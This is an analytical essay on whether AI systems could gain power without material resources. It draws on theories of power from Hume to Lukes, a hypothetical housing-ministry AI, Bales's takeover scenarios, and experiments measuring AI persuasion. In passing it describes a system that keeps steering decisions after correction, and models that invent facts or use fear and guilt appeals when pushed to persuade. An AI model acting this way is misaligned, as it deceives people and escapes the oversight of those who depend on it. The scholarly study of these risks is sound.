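# Non-material power of AI systems: legitimacy, persuasion and control of information

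## What power without physical resources means

Non-material power is the ability to get others to act as one wants through their beliefs, desires, information or acceptance of authority, without controlling physical resources. A priest who settles a family quarrel uses it, and so does a private secretary who decides which letters the minister reads. Philosophers and sociologists have argued about this kind of power for centuries, mostly to explain how small groups govern large ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that write, summarise, give advice and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. They now raise the question of whether such a system could gain decisive influence over human affairs without first seizing money, machines, weapons or territory. Influence is decisive when it is large and lasting enough to settle major outcomes despite opposition.

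A hypothetical government ministry uses a single AI system to draft its letters, summarise its files and advise its minister. The system owns nothing and commands nobody, and the ministry could cancel the contract tomorrow. Whether the system has any power there depends a good deal on how one defines power.

### Whether resources have to come first

Hardly anyone disputes that ruling eventually requires physical resources, but people disagree about whether an actor must control those resources before it can influence people. Many would say it must, and that an AI system without them therefore has no power worth worrying about. The system is software that runs on chips somebody else owns and electricity somebody else supplies. On this view, it would have to acquire chips, energy, money or weapons before it could prevail against human opposition, so anyone afraid of it should watch data centres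 and bank transfers.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that even rule by force depends on opinion. He found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. Force, he reasoned, is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he still had to lead his own guards by their opinion. The opinions Hume had in mind were that the government serves the general advantage, that its rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property.

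Hume then considered fear and self-interest as alternatives to opinion as sources of power. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself. Others fear him because people will carry out his orders, and those people must already accept his authority or believe that everyone else does. Hope of reward also depends on existing authority, since nobody expects favours from a man without standing. Hume thought that writers who made property the foundation of all government had gone too far, because power and property can lie in different hands for long periods. But he thought property strongly influenced power, and observed that a wealthy class with even a small constitutional share in power tends to expand that share until its power matches its property, as the House of Commons had done.

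The German sociologist Max Weber is harder to classify. Who Rules America's *studying power* quotes his definition of power as the chance of people to realise their own will in a social action even against resistance. This leaves open whether they use force, money or religious standing. Weber treated authority as a special case of power, as the American political scientist Robert Dahl noted in *The Concept of Power* (1957), and gave particular weight to legitimate authority. Legitimacy in this sense is the belief, justified or not, of those subject to an authority that it has a right to be obeyed. Weber distinguished several grounds for this belief. Yet he also defined the state by its claim to legitimate violence, and for that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On violence*, counted him among the many theorists who treat power as a milder form of violence.

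Arendt distinguished power from violence, which depends on implements. She defined power as the human ability to act in concert, which belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. As evidence, she pointed out that governments have always had overwhelmingly better weapons than their citizens, but revolutions still succeed, because the advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, the arms changed hands within hours. When student protests shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle could not rely on commands alone, so he travelled to Germany to see his generals and made concessions in return for their support.

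Arendt conceded that violence can always destroy power. She wrote that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been massacre and submission. She also conceded that robot soldiers would allow one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased. Rulers therefore depend on the ruled only as long as they need people to carry out their orders. An actor with an army of obedient machines would escape that dependence, but the army would itself be material power. An actor with nothing except other people's support remains exposed to anyone whose troops still follow orders.

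In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (2013), an abridgement of his 1973 book, the American political scientist Gene Sharp turns this idea into a practical theory for people who want to bring down governments. He argues that rulers have no power of their own. Their power comes from authority, habits and shared faith, material resources, sanctions, and the number and skills of the people who help them, all of which depend on obedience. Even punishment does, because shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch leaves it undug. The fear of being shot can get it dug, but only if the men decide to obey. People also obey out of habit, moral obligation, indifference or a lack of self-confidence, among other reasons. All these reasons can change, so subjects can withdraw their consent, which is most effective when whole organisations such as unions, churches or the civil service do it together.

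Sharp counts frightened submission as a form of consent, so his conclusion that all government rests on consent is weaker than it sounds and does not tell us how hard it would be to stop submitting. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Brian Martin, 1989) illustrates this with a factory. The workers could in principle leave and set up production somewhere else, but in practice the new site would belong to another owner, the police would evict them, and their old employer would hire replacements. Martin also thought that dividing people into rulers and subjects fits bureaucracies badly, since almost everyone in one has both superiors and subordinates. He added that technology helps decide whether refusal is practicable, because a community that can feed and shelter itself is better placed to refuse than one that relies on distant suppliers.

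For human rulers, Hume, Arendt and Sharp make the stronger case about whether support or material power comes first. Weapons and money turn into power only through people who use them on a ruler's behalf, and the ruler has to win over some of those people before giving any orders. In this light, an AI system's reliance on other people's chips looks rather like a king's reliance on other people's bread. It is a weakness to the extent that the suppliers are ready to stop supplying. But none of the three shows that opinion is enough by itself. Sharp includes material resources in his list of sources of power, and Martin's factory workers may have nowhere else to go, whatever they believe.

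Arendt and Hume leave open how many people must share an opinion for power to rest on it. Arendt wrote that power depends on opinion and on the number of people who share it. Hume thought a government was very secure even if the right opinion prevailed only among those who controlled its armed force. If Hume is right, the support of a few well-placed people may be enough without that of the wider population. In a ministry, that could mean the minister and a handful of senior officials.

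### Power over and power to

Weber and Arendt disagree partly because they use the word "power" for different things. In a preface published by Circus Bazaar (2025), the social theorist Steven Lukes distinguishes "power over", which is getting others to comply, from "power to", which is being able to bring about results. He adds "power with", the cooperative kind that people have when they act together. Weber was defining power over, while Arendt meant something close to power with. Lukes himself attributes power to human agents and not to machines.

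Lukes argued in *Power* (2021, first published in 1974) that Arendt had shaped her definition of power to suit an ideal of consenting citizens who argue rationally, and so had left out domination. The objection seems fair for the present purpose, because anyone worried about a hidden manipulator needs a concept of power that includes manipulation.

An agent can have the power to do things without having power over people. A locksmith may be able to open every door in the street, but that doesn't make the residents obey him. Similarly, an AI system's ability to solve very hard problems doesn't establish that anyone will comply with it, so its influence can't be inferred directly from its abilities.

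### Winning disputes, choosing them and preventing them

From the 1950s to the 1970s, political scientists debated how an observer could tell that one party has power over another. Each round of the debate widened the range of things an investigator has to look for.

Dahl began with two men in the road. One stands on a street corner and "commands" all drivers to keep to the right. They do, and we think he is mad. The other is a policeman who orders the traffic to turn where it would normally go straight on, and it turns. Only the policeman has power over the drivers, because only he gets them to do something they would not otherwise do. Dahl turned this into a measure. Let x be the response, say a student called Jones reading a certain book over the holidays, and let w be the act that is meant to produce it, here a threat to fail him. The amount of power, M, is the difference between two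 probabilities:

M = P(x given w) − P(x given no w)

M measures power as the change an act makes in the probability of an outcome. If Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading the book when left alone and a 99 in 100 chance under threat, M is 0.98. If the American Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President and 0.1 without one, the President's power in that matter is 0.3. M is zero when the act makes no difference and negative when it makes the outcome less likely, as when a father's request to mow the lawn reliably leads his son to go swimming instead.

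Dahl also required that the act come before the response and that some connection exist between the parties. He illustrated the rule about timing with a company whose president announces new policies and at once secures the compliance of all the top officials, although the head of the sales department had proposed every one of the policies to the president first. Likewise, if the minister signs nine out of ten of the AI system's drafts, that figure does not measure the system's power, because the minister might have signed much the same letters if a junior official had written them. Measuring its power requires comparing what the minister signs with what the minister would have signed without the system.

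According to Dahl, a full statement of an actor's power names its base (the resources the actor can exploit), the means of using them, the scope of the responses and the amount of power. He saw no satisfying way to combine these. He could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought one could not say which of them had more power without being ready to treat the two relationships as comparable. Claims that one actor is "more powerful" than another, without specifying in what matter, have the same problem.

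When Dahl studied New Haven, he looked at decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations, and counted who got proposals adopted, who vetoed them and who lost. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Power in this sense means winning open disputes. For example, a manager exercises it by opening a shop on Sundays over the staff's objections.

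Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in 1962 that power has two faces and that Dahl had studied only one. A group also has power if it can keep an issue from coming up. They borrowed a phrase from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who had called organisation "the mobilization of bias" because it brings some issues into politics and keeps others out. In the shop, the manager draws up the list for the monthly staff meeting and never includes Sunday opening, so no one is outvoted on it. This is agenda-setting, deciding which issues and options come up for decision and in what order. Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision" for blocking a challenge before it comes up for decision.

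They also distinguished several ways one party gets another to comply, including authority and manipulation. People comply with authority because they find the command reasonable by their own values or accept the procedure behind it. People who are manipulated comply without recognising where the demand came from or exactly what it is. Both can look like calm agreement from the outside.

Their idea was easier to state than to study. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized it for conflating silences that somebody had covertly arranged with silences that came from the general bias of the system. If the ministry's weekly summary never mentions a certain kind of complaint, someone may have arranged the omission, or the template may have no place for complaints. These two causes call for different remedies.

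Bachrach and Baratz still recognized power only where someone had a grievance. If an investigator could find nobody with a complaint, even a private one, they were willing to presume that people agreed. Lukes argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising at all, by shaping what people perceive and want so that they accept their place. They may see no alternative to it, think it natural, or value it. He thought control of information, the mass media and ordinary upbringing could all have this effect. Brad Anderson's *Dimensions of power* gives a workplace example. A business praises hard work as a sign of good character and promotes those who show it. In time an employee comes to believe this too, and gladly works unpaid weekend overtime when the company asks. Lukes's three dimensions of power are winning open disputes, deciding what gets disputed, and preference-shaping,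 which is changing what people want so that they comply without a dispute.

When power works by shaping preferences, a manipulated consensus looks the same as a real one. A contented employee, for example, may just enjoy the job. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl, had objected in 1963 that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to people can dismiss any disagreement as false consciousness, so no evidence can prove him wrong. Lukes answered that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. The anthropologist James Scott made a different objection, arguing that dominated people are always resisting covertly and that their contentment is mostly a performance. Lukes rejected that too, but Scott's point is a useful warning against assuming that people who comply also believe.

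Polsby's complaint sets a standard of proof for the idea without refuting it. Anyone who claims that an actor has shaped people's wants must explain what those people would have wanted otherwise. This applies Dahl's comparison to wants instead of acts. Lukes himself noted that Dahl's definition doesn't require open conflict, although the method Dahl and his allies used in the field did.

In 1974 Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. He later came to regard this as a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and because a person can be powerful by advancing other people's interests. This considerably widens the inquiry about AI systems, since a system may have power over people even when it gives them good advice that they are glad to follow.

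### What power draws on

*Lukes on power* (2010) makes two objections to the scheme. The first is that the "dimensions" are more like tools in a toolkit than quantities that vary independently. The second is that Lukes says very little about the social mechanisms that let anyone use them, such as why a manager can set the agenda but a cleaner can't. The sociologist Michael Mann spent decades on such questions, in a history of power from the Neolithic to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

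Mann divides social power into four sources: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power rests on meaning, norms and ritual, and is usually found in organised religion, according to the P2P Foundation's *Four Power Networks Theory of Michael Mann*. Economic power rests on organising the production and exchange of what people need, military power on organised physical force, and political power on a state's central regulation of a territory. Mann told Maya Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that his part in the campaign for nuclear disarmament persuaded him to add military power to Weber's three sources. Each source develops by its own logic, he says, but they interact in ways that no theory can predict, and people who hold one often use it to gain another.

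Mann's theory includes non-material power but does not treat it as strong. He does not reduce ideas to economics, but he holds that ruling classes live, build and make war on what they extract from producers. In a later volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, he judged that economic and military power did most to shape Western society in the eighteenth century. He also told Adereth that his treatment of ideology was "fairly weak at first" and that he was still developing it. Anyone who cites Mann to show that people can rule through beliefs alone is relying on the part of his theory that he trusted least.

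Mann's more useful lesson is that a source of power has little effect until a network of people carries it to where it is needed. He distinguishes authoritative power, in which someone gives orders and others knowingly obey, from diffused power, which spreads without a commander. Armies are the typical example of the first. Markets are the typical example of the second, since a change in prices alters what millions of people buy without anyone ordering it. He also separates a state's despotic power, which is what its rulers may do without asking anyone, from its infrastructural power, which is its capacity to get decisions carried out across the country.

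Hume described a sultan who was master of any subject's life and fortune, yet could not impose a new tax. Hume attributed this to opinion. Mann's distinction suggests a further reason, that the sultan had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. He could have one man killed with only a guard, but to tax everybody he needed clerks, registers and collectors in every district. An AI system in a ministry has no such network of its own, but it would not need one if the ministry issued the system's drafts as its own circulars, which inspectors and paying offices already act on.

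Lukes describes how power works and Mann what it draws on, so a case of power has a place in both schemes.

| What power draws on (Mann) | Winning open disputes | Deciding what gets disputed | Shaping what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological | A church council rules against a dissenter, who submits | Clergy treat a doctrine as closed to discussion | Believers come to value obedience for its own sake |
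| Economic | An employer ends a strike by threatening dismissals | A town council never proposes a tax that its largest firm would hate | Staff come to see unpaid overtime as good character |
| Military | An army forces a city to surrender | Fear of a coup keeps the army's budget out of parliament | Recruits learn to want the regiment's approval |
| Political | A majority outvotes a minority | A committee chair leaves a bill off the timetable | Schools teach children to see the state's claim to rule as natural |

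Non-material power does not correspond to any single row or column. Threats of dismissal and fear of a coup both work on people's minds, but they depend on someone's control of jobs or guns. An adviser with no physical resources, however, can win an open dispute if nobody else in the room has the figures. If the ministry's system had power, that power would belong mainly in the political row but could appear in every column. A briefing could settle a quarrel between two departments, a summary could leave out a complaint, or years of drafts could teach young officials what a sensible policy looks like.

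## Stating whose power is being judged

The claim that "AI is gaining power" cannot be proved false until the speaker specifies who would hold the power, over whom and in what matters. In *Power and International Relations*, the international relations scholar David Baldwin explains why with an argument from the political scientist Jack Nagel. Power is a kind of causing, so "X has power" is incomplete in the same way as "X causes", even though it sounds sensible. The speaker has to add what X causes, and in whom.

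Baldwin's list of what a fuller statement contains overlaps with Dahl's list of base, means, scope and amount. Baldwin adds domain, which is how many people the actor affects, and costs, which are what each side gives up. He includes costs because some theorists credit an actor with more power if it can get others to do things that require them to give up a lot.

People often skip these details and count resources instead. Baldwin compares that to asking whether someone holds a good hand of cards without saying whether the game is poker or bridge. Likewise, the value of an AI system's test scores, user numbers and data centres depends on whom it would have to influence, and about what.

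Dahl found a similar fault in a well-known study of a large city in the southern United States. The researchers asked local leaders which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on a community project. The answers seemed to reveal a small group at the top, but the question did not distinguish taxes from schools or new industry, so the same answers could have come from a city where different people led on different matters. A survey that found officials "relying on AI" would have the same weakness if it did not separate help with spelling from help with policy.

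Suppose the hypothetical ministry deals with housing and its officials decide which towns receive grants to build or repair homes. A testable claim about its AI system could then look like this.

| What the claim has to state | The ministry's case |
|---|---|
| Who holds the power | The AI system, as distinct from its developer and the minister |
| Over whom | The minister and the senior officials who approve grants |
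| On which matters | Which towns receive housing grants, and for what |
| By what means | What the system includes, omits and recommends in its summaries, drafts and advice |
| How much | At least one decision in five differs from what officials would have decided using briefings by experienced civil servants |
| By when | Within three years of the system's introduction |
| What would be decisive | The system still settles most of the large grants after officials have noticed its influence and tried to reverse it |

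One in five is an arbitrary threshold, but whoever makes the claim should choose it before looking at the evidence. The claim can also be partly true. The system might change a third of the small repair grants and none of the large ones, or change many decisions only until somebody objects.

Dahl could not always make the comparison his measure requires. He and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their influence on the Senate's votes between 1946 and 1954, but they had no record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used how the senator voted instead. A senator who did nothing beforehand and then sided with the likely winners would have looked influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An AI system that has learned the minister's tastes and drafts to suit them poses the same problem, even though its draft comes before the minister signs.

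### The system, its developer or its user

The holder of the power is the hardest part of the claim to specify. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales, separates several ways in which humanity could lose power. A group of people might use AI systems to seize it from everyone else. AI might make the world too complicated for people to understand or steer, even though nobody had taken power from them. Or AI systems might seize power themselves, which Bales calls takeover. In the ministry, these would correspond to a developer steering housing policy through its product, a system whose errors steer the policy without anyone knowing, and a system steering the policy towards a goal of its own. An official who saw only that the grants were going to odd places could not tell which of these was happening.

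In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes says that only human agents hold power. He connects this view to the fact that we hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests. He declines to predict how AI will affect power, except to observe that it favours people with the expertise to use it. He draws the view that AI models are not agents from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025).

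Farrell and colleagues compare large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number, and a language model condenses a large body of human writing into something that people can question. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Intelligent agents, by contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals. They suggest that people mistake models for agents because characters are easier to think about than large social systems.

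In March 2025, they granted that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but thought existing systems were very far from being one. Their description fits chatbots better than it fits systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Even if they are right, such a technology can have large effects. Farrell and colleagues trace the 2008 financial crisis partly to central banks that had reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. The variables had no aims, but they affected what the bankers saw and therefore what they did.

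In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on what the systems do and leave open whether any of them is conscious or a person. They note that lawyers came to treat companies as actors because other people already had to negotiate with them, not because anyone thought companies had souls. They count an entity as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. For example, a bank responds to such a decision when it freezes an account because its fraud-detection system raised an alarm. Markets do not qualify, because they have no clear boundaries and produce no decisions that anyone can trace to a single source.

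The framework includes five kinds of power, any of which an AI system might in principle hold. Economic power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources. Epistemic power is control over data and what passes for fact, and narrative power is the ability to shape how people interpret the facts. Authoritative power rests on an accepted right to command, and physical power on force or control of movement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find that AI's power today is mainly epistemic and narrative, and think that control of facts strengthens all the other kinds. They also think an AI system borrows its legitimacy from the people and institutions that rely on it. The ministry's system fits this account well, since it influences what officials read, and its drafts carry weight because the minister signs them.

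Their criterion detects dependence well but does not identify who holds the power. A traffic light fully meets the criterion because drivers plan around it, treat red as a decision and cannot switch it off, yet the power belongs to the authority that sets the signals.

*Automatic Authorities*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), adds a condition about control. It defines automatic authorities as automated systems used to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar's rough rule is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that only applies rules somebody else wrote is a tool, so the people who deployed it hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works too fast and on too large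 a scale for those people to control, then perhaps the system itself holds power, even if it is neither conscious nor a moral agent. Lazar thinks dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly have power over their users.

That judgement seems too quick. Lazar also observes that when a developer's model refuses to produce a picture of a celebrity, for example, the developer is in effect governing its users through the model. The company clearly controls what the model refuses, but it doesn't control a political slant that nobody chose or has noticed. Who holds the power can therefore vary from one matter to another within a single system.

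### Seeing whom the outcome follows

Lazar's condition suggests a working test, which is to find a case where the developer wants one thing and the system does another, and see which of them the outcome follows. The same test can be applied to the user and the system. When all three agree, the test cannot show whose power determined the outcome.

*The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) describes a case in which a machine acted against its user's intention. In December 2016 a terrorist drove a hijacked lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed twelve people. The lorry stopped sooner than anyone expected because its automatic braking system had detected the collisions, though some people speculated that its original driver had fought the attacker for control. The brakes worked as their makers had designed them to, so the power to stop the lorry belonged to the makers, although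 none of them was there.

Suppose the developer of the ministry's system has instructed it to treat repairs and new building even-handedly, but its summaries make repairs look cheaper than they are. Officials choose repairs for 70 towns in 100, when accurate summaries would have led them to choose repairs for 50. By Dahl's measure, the slant has an effect of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Then an official notices the slant, and the developer corrects it.

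If the figure falls back to 50, the developer could have controlled the outcome all along but did not know there was anything to control. A developer that knew and did nothing would be using the system, whatever its instructions said. If the figure stays near 70 because the system finds another way to favour repairs, the outcome follows what the system favours. The figure might also stay there because officials have come to believe in repairs. In that case the system has had a lasting effect, but it is doubtful whether it still has power over them, since they would do the same if the ministry switched it off.

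People can easily mistake a company's power for the power of its technology. Lazar recounts that during the Covid-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only by using a Bluetooth protocol from Google and Apple. The companies had designed it to protect privacy by avoiding a central database, so the apps could not support human contact tracers. Google and Apple had decided a question of public policy, and could have decided it differently, though a health official might have described the result as a technical limit of the phones.

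Shevlane and Dafoe treat AI in general as a tool of this sort, which helps one actor restrict, reward, instruct or persuade another. Automation can help its owner exercise power over more people, succeed more often, or influence more kinds of behaviour. They compare it with the punched-card machines that governments once used to process censuses. The United States took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census by older methods, but only two to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census by machine. In 1911 the machines let the British state ask how many children each household had and compare the answers with the fathers' occupations, with future eugenics policies in mind. We would normally say that the state, rather than the machines, gained power over British families.

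Someone who looks only for an owner's intentions, however, will miss effects that nobody intended. When the US Federal Reserve raises interest rates for domestic reasons, it affects economies around the world, and Baldwin sees no need for a new concept of power to cover this. Dahl's measure does not depend on intent either. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues collect several examples from AI:

- Amazon's recruiting program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", because it had learned from past hiring in a male-dominated industry.
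- A widely used healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and the health system had spent less on them.
- In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams and had an algorithm assign the grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools on the basis of past results.

Each system departed from its owner's stated purpose, and for a time the outcome matched the system's output rather than that purpose. But Amazon scrapped its program once it discovered the fault, and the government returned to teachers' assessments after a public outcry. Both systems got their results because people had not yet noticed or objected, so their influence was real but not decisive.

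Unintended problems of this kind are perhaps the most likely ones for the ministry. *AI as Social Technology* explains that training a statistical model for good average performance makes it worse in rare situations, and that the model may give no sign when it is in one. A town with an unusual housing problem could therefore get the least reliable summary. Small distortions also add up. In Lazar's example, shifting each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent could change the result. Similarly, if every ministry used the same system, a slant too slight to notice in any one briefing could redirect a lot of money.

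Lukes warns that looking for hidden power can lead to unsupported claims of responsibility and, at the extreme, to conspiracy theories. Separating cause from blame helps. The system may cause the slant in the grants, while the people who installed it without checking it remain responsible.

### What people would lose

If an AI system became powerful, people would not necessarily lose anything. According to Bales, the simplest argument that they would uses "power" in two senses. People who predict that AI systems will seek power usually mean "power to", such as money, technology and anything else that helps with almost any goal. The argument then treats one side's gain as the other side's loss, which is true only of some kinds of "power over" people. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer may become rich and influential, while the patients become more able to live as they wish.

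Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means being subject to someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who directs willing players for their own good has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, and disenfranchisement is losing influence over the course of civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. Bales imagines humans flourishing on Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy and give them no say in it. Officials with pleasant work and good pensions could be similarly disenfranchised if the system steered the grants, so their contentment would not show that they were still in charge.

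An AI system could also influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, presumably because humans would still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

He considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative and unsettled. It is strongest if some AI systems pursue large, long-term goals that humans cannot control. The argument that they would seek power over people holds only if they are also strong enough to get it, yet weak enough to gain from human labour or fear human resistance. A system with no money or machines of its own is easily weak enough, because it depends on people for everything it does in the physical world. Whether it could also be strong enough depends first on how well it can change people's minds.

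## Measuring how well AI persuades

Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who had a persuasive conversation to similar people who did not. Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as "the government should build more council homes", often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. One group talks to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement. The other, the control group, chats about something harmless or watches an unrelated video. Everyone then rates the statement again, and some researchers ask for a third rating weeks or months later.

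Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 52 after the persuasive chats, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. Answers drift a little even when nobody argues, so the effect is 52 − 42 = 10 points. The control group shows what people would have thought without the conversation, a comparison Dahl lacked for his senators.

An average shift of 10 points on such a scale does not mean that 10 people in 100 changed sides. Some researchers therefore sort the answers into support and non-support, and report the change in the share of people who support the statement. A small average shift can move many people from non-support to support or hardly any, so results from the two methods can't be ranked against each other.

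Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the experiments measure the two together, so someone who changes their mind because of an invented statistic counts the same as someone who changes it because of a real one.

### AI against human persuaders

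Until recently, AI systems were about as persuasive as people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found no difference on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI system held a conversation or wrote a single message.

Newer models are more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the 87 best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the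 issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems moved opinion by 8.2 points more than the ordinary workers, 5.6 more than the tournament's best performers and 4.6 more than the debaters. They also moved it by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, whom the researchers tested later. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

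The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own old conversations. The debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

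So the AI systems' advantage seems to come more from how much and how fast they can write than from any special insight into people, and it may not carry over to speech. The platform also blocked copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared paragraphs as a real campaigner might. They were also talking to strangers, and an adviser whom the minister has trusted for ten years might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

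The fourth experiment measured behaviour instead of opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They talked with either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants gave real money, but the amounts were small and came from a bonus the researchers had just given them.

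A Google DeepMind experiment suggests that such results depend on the subject and the country. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending*, the experiment involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who could sign petitions, donate or invest in a fictional fund. The company's Gemini 3 Pro model influenced financial choices most and health choices least, and Indian participants responded differently from the other two groups. The model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when explicitly instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. However, the frequency of these tactics did not reliably predict how much the model influenced participants.

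### Information as the mechanism

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) think the AI systems were more persuasive than the humans because they made more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI averaged about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed one 12. This measure, called information density, accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After controlling for information density, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

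The researchers could not tell why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers often varied several features at once and used statistics to estimate how much each one contributed to persuasion.

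| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of the GPT-4o model instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Open models with a second model picking the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
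| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The last row matters because many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly better than a generic one. The larger experiments found that tailoring helped a little and conversation helped considerably.

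In the third row, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. Anyone can download and adapt such models, so a large company cannot keep persuasive AI to itself by restricting access to its own products.

Models were less accurate when they were made more persuasive. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers instructed it to rely on information. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, senior author David Rand said that a model that runs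 out of good evidence starts making things up.

Falsehood by itself does not seem to make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, people are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

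More recent evidence from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) complicates this account. The same instruction to rely on information made some models more persuasive and others less so. It raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers also had a model rate 4,790 conversations. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link with changes of mind, while urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest link. This link could arise because chatbots suggest a petition mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

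Information density remains the best explanation for the AI's lead over human debaters, because the lead vanished when the researchers limited how much the AI could write. But the limit also changed the rhythm and length of the conversation, so it would be rash to assume that adding facts makes any model more persuasive.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about policy may be easier to change than votes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues tested this. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Smithsonian magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris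 supporters moved more than two points towards Trump.

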